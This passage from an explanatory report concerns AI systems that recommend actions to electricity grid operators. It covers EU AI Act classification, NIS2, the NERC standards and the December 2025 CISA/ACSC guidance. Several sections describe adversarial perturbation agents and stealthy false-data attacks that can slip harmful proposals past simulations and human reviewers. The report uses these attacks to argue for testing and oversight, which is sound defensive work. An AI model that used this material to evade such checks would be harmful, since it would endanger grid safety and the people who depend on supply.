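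These ratings are expert judgements, and Stewart and colleagues stress that the same use could rate higher or lower at another utility. The list does not include AI systems that recommend grid actions. Such a system probably belongs between fault location and autonomous control if a human properly checks each proposal, but it is close to autonomous control in practice if operators approve nearly everything.

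The same reasoning can apply to individual proposals:

| What could happen if the advice is wrong | Reasonable checks before acting |
|---|---|
| Generation costs more for a short time | Simulation, with a later review of costs |
| A line near its limit carries more power | Simulation and an independent reading for that line |
| A plant shuts down and needs hours to restart | The same, plus a worst-case check over plausible states |
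| Consumers lose power | All of these, plus a call to the substation and a second qualified person |

A missed overload produces no proposal to check, so the control room should also run the worst-case check whenever a line is heavily loaded.

Stewart and colleagues advise utilities to introduce AI in stages, starting with several months in "shadow mode", in which the tool makes recommendations that nobody carries out. They suggest allowing more automation only after the tool meets a target, for example 99 per cent correct recommendations. A tool could meet that target on unaltered data and still fail badly under attack. The trial should therefore also run a perturbation agent on a copy of the live data and record how many harmful proposals get past the simulation, the independent readings and the operators.

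## What do laws and official guidance ask of operators?

Operators in the European Union and North America must by law secure their control systems and, in some cases, check the quality of their measurements. The EU AI Act also requires robustness and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which may not include grid recommenders. The most specific official advice on AI in control systems comes from cybersecurity agencies and is voluntary. None of these documents specifies how well a recommender must perform when its data are false.

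### Is a grid recommender high-risk under the AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure could endanger them. Software that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

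A congestion tool could fall on either side. If it only picks the cheapest of several redispatch plans that other software has already found safe, it optimises cost. If operators rely on it to find overloads that would follow a failure on the grid, it helps prevent damage and blackouts. The provider determines the intended purpose, so one that describes the tool as a cost optimiser can argue for lighter treatment. However, the second part of the definition still depends on what would happen if the tool failed.

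The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, before the amended definition became law. According to a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft also requires that the organisation using the system be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same recommender could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. The European Commission gives several examples for electricity:

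| AI system | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | Not high-risk |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage so that the operator can act | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | Not high-risk |
| Monitors the grid's communication networks for cyberattacks | Not high-risk |

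The first two are hard to tell apart. The third is the closest to a system that recommends grid actions. The Commission reasons that it only adds to the operator's options and that a wrong warning does not itself cause an outage. That is true of a single warning to an attentive operator, but the reasoning leaves out an operator who acts on a false warning and weakens the grid, and one who receives so many warnings that they don't read a real one.

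The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that under the draft, a system can be classified as high-risk even if a human is involved. The rules could also treat a false-data detector more strictly than the recommender it protects. A detector that supports decisions on grid stability resembles the first example, while one that serves only cybersecurity is exempt.

The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. Until then, an operator would be wise to record why it classified its recommender as it did.

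Some optimisers may not legally count as AI. Separate Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude certain well-established optimisation methods from the definition of an AI system. This exclusion might cover the first version of GridOptions, because it does not learn from data.

### Robustness, oversight and self-assessment

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, and backup plans are one permitted way to achieve this. It must also be protected against outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities, with measures that address, where appropriate, poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

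This wording clearly covers perturbation agents that push a learned policy towards a bad action. It fits a stealthy attack on state estimation less well, because the false state comes from outside the recommender and a provider could argue that its product worked correctly. The operator would then have to address the risk under its other security duties, so the purchase contract should specify who is responsible for checking the data.

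Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject its advice and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

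These duties give an operator good grounds to demand an off-switch and training, but they do not limit the number of requests per hour. An operator whose screens all show the same false state may also meet every condition in Article 14 and still approve a harmful action.

Before a high-risk system enters service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. For systems used in electricity supply, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. A grid company that builds a recommender for its own control room is both provider and user, so it would assess its own work.

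Under the 2026 amendments, some products can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A product qualifies if it falls under that law and meets the conditions in it. The provider still has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

### Which dates apply after the 2026 amendments?

The high-risk duties for electricity supply were due to apply from August 2026. The amendments moved them:

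| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The duty to support staff knowledge of AI, which the 2026 amendments made less strict |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for critical infrastructure, including Articles 14 and 15 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that fall under EU product safety law |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

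A system that enters service before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for use by public authorities. A control room could therefore run a recommender installed before that date for years without having to meet Article 15. The duty concerning staff knowledge of AI already applies to systems in every risk class, but employers do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

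### European rules on networks and electricity flows

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers the security of essential services, including electricity transmission. National laws based on it require operators to manage risks to their networks and information systems, including risks to the integrity and authenticity of data. Operators must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours, so these deadlines do little about a stealthy attack until somebody notices it.

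The European Union also has a network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows. Its duties depend on whether a cyberattack on an organisation would have a high or critical impact on those flows. A provisional list of relevant processes from the EU DSO Entity, which represents distribution companies, includes the common grid model that planners share and the monitoring and control of the transmission system. A recommender that uses live data, or a day-ahead tool like GridOptions, would therefore depend on processes that the code is meant to protect.

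The code's risk assessment is broad enough to include false data. The *Supporting document risk assessment methodology* explains that assessors consider what would happen if an attacker compromised the integrity of information, as well as its confidentiality or availability. ENTSO-E and EU DSO Entity's *Provisional list of standards* (2025) suggests technical standards for implementing the controls. One is IEC 62351, which covers the security of power-system data and communications, although secure communication cannot reveal that a meter has been compromised.

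Under the *Supporting document CACS methodology*, organisations also have to classify the cause of an anomaly as malicious, not malicious or uncertain, and events that are not malicious fall outside the code. An organisation could mistake false readings from an attack for a broken meter and wrongly treat them as outside the code. A control room should keep the original readings until it has ruled out an attack, because they may be the only evidence.

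None of these security rules sets a test for AI advice. They protect the data and computers on which a recommender depends.

### What NERC requires and what it advises

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. One of them, TOP-010, requires transmission operators to have a process for judging the quality of real-time data, showing that quality to the people on shift and dealing with problems. It also requires a monitor that notifies them if the alarm software fails. FirstEnergy's operators had no such monitor in 2003. These quality checks catch missing, outdated or implausible values, so they miss a stealthy attack that supplies current, plausible ones.

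Another standard, CIP-012, requires operators to protect real-time data sent between control centres from unauthorised changes. It does not cover the link from a substation to a control centre, where an attacker could alter field measurements before state estimation.

NERC appears to have no binding standard on AI recommendations, and its work on AI in real-time operations has so far been advisory. It has published a white paper on the subject, and Texas RE (2026), one of its regional organisations, held a talk in March on uses of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce the risks. NERC also issues voluntary guidelines on new risks, such as one in May 2026 on very large electricity consumers. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) notes that this guideline creates no binding standard, though it suggests wider regulation may follow.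 Voluntary guidance on AI could likewise lead to wider regulation.

A North American operator remains responsible for the grid whether an AI system or a colleague recommended the action. Existing standards therefore apply to the results of a bad recommendation, but they do not require anyone to test the AI system that produced it.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. Seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined them in publishing it. The guidance mainly covers machine learning and language models, but the agencies say it may also apply to conventional statistical and rule-based automation. Operators of a tool like GridOptions can therefore use it even if the AI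 Act does not cover their software.

The agencies warn that alarm errors from AI can distract operators, increase their mental workload and lead to further mistakes. They advise operators to know how often a system raises false positives and how that compares with the base rate of true positives. This is sound advice where attacks are rare. In their example of a fictional maintenance tool, the agencies say false alarms have to be "rare" but give no number.

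They prefer designs that push data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI system has no permanent way in. One-way transfer and a monitored storage area can enforce this. An attacker who takes over the AI system then cannot easily use it to reach the equipment. However, a false measurement will pass through a one-way link as easily as a correct one. The path that carries the AI system's advice back to the operator also needs protection.

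Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies recommend setting thresholds in advance for when to switch, and including AI failures in incident plans. They also suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors. This is the document's most useful advice against a stealthy attack, provided the attacker cannot also reach those sensors.

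They are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because such models can invent plausible but false information. This wording is about making decisions, so it would not forbid an assistant that retrieves a procedure or summarises outage tickets. But an operator who accepts a summary without checking it has in effect let the model make part of the decision.

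The agencies suggest that organisations use their existing process for approving changes when an AI only gives recommendations. This process suits a day-ahead switching plan much better than a proposal an operator has to judge within 15 minutes.

### The missing pass mark

Article 15 demands an "appropriate" level of robustness, and someone has to turn that into a test. The closest international standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2, which describes how to use formal methods to assess neural networks. One of the properties it defines is stability, which for a recommender could mean that

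π(s′) = π(s) for every s′ within a distance ε of s

Here π is the policy, s is the true input and s′ is an altered input. The standard was written mainly for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and regression models, which predict numbers. Stability is a sensible goal for an image classifier because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat.

A grid recommender sometimes has to change its advice after a small change in its input. In the three-bus network, line 1–3 has a limit of 85 MW. If the stability test allows input changes of 10 per cent, a true flow of 80 MW could appear as anything from 72 to 88 MW. A recommender that responds correctly to the reading will propose redispatch at 88 MW and nothing at 72 MW. It will therefore fail the test at every true flow between about 77 and 94 MW, where its advice matters most. A recommender also fails if it moves from one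 switching action to another that is equally good.

Measuring the effect on the grid avoids this problem but doesn't settle which attacker to test against. If a recommender had to keep 90 per cent of its normal reward to pass, the one that Tjhay and colleagues tested would pass against their gradient agent and fail against their learned attacker. An average can also hide a rare disaster, since a recommender could keep 99 per cent of its reward over a year and lose the rest in one blackout.

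There appears to be no agreed pass mark for a grid recommender. A meaningful one would have to specify what the attacker knows and can alter, whether the false readings must pass the residual test, how many real overloads are allowed, and whether a human reviews the advice.

### What standards bodies and engineers propose

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are developing standards to support the AI Act, including ones on accuracy and robustness, human oversight and cybersecurity. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has formally accepted for this purpose, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The EU said it postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because these standards were late. The standards are meant for many sectors, so a grid company will probably still need to define its own test attacks and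 limits.

CISA and ASD's ACSC see a similar problem internationally, because current AI standards mostly suit office and business computing. They list three documents from ETSI, another European standards body, on the security of AI models and their data. They advise operators to check how far these documents apply to control systems.

In a paper for CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026) propose an AI development process designed for power systems. The stages are specifying requirements, developing the system offline and operating it online under supervision. A project must meet criteria at each stage before going on to the next. Their case study is an AI system that chooses settings for protection equipment, so the process is still unproven for congestion advice.

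The approach suits testing against false data well, because a project would have to agree on the attacks and limits before anyone sees the results. For a grid recommender, the project could use the first stage to decide which readings an attacker might alter and how many harmful proposals are tolerable. It could then test the recommender in simulation in the second stage and in a supervised trial with real operators in the third.

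### Evidence an assessor could request now

An auditor, buyer or regulator does not have to wait for a standard. The following evidence is already possible to produce:

| Evidence | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A written purpose and legal classification | Shows which duties the provider accepts |
| A list of all data sources, including text, and who can change each one | Shows where false data could enter and which readings are independent |
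| Results against random faults, calculated attacks and a learned attacker | Prevents the provider from choosing only a weak attacker |
| Results with false readings that pass the residual test | Tests the recommender and the control room's other checks together |
| False alerts per shift, and total requests per operator at peak times | Shows whether people have time to judge them |
| A trial in which operators receive some false data | Measures human oversight instead of assuming it |
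| A timed exercise in switching to conventional tools | Shows that the fallback works during a busy shift |
| Logs of inputs, advice and operators' decisions | Allows investigators to reconstruct an incident |
| Rules for repeating the tests after retraining or a change to the grid | Keeps old results from covering a different system |

The assessor should ask for the worst individual cases, the averages, and the true state of the simulated grid after each action. If a grid company built the recommender itself, people outside the development team should choose and run the attacks, because the AI Act's self-assessment does not require an outside examiner.
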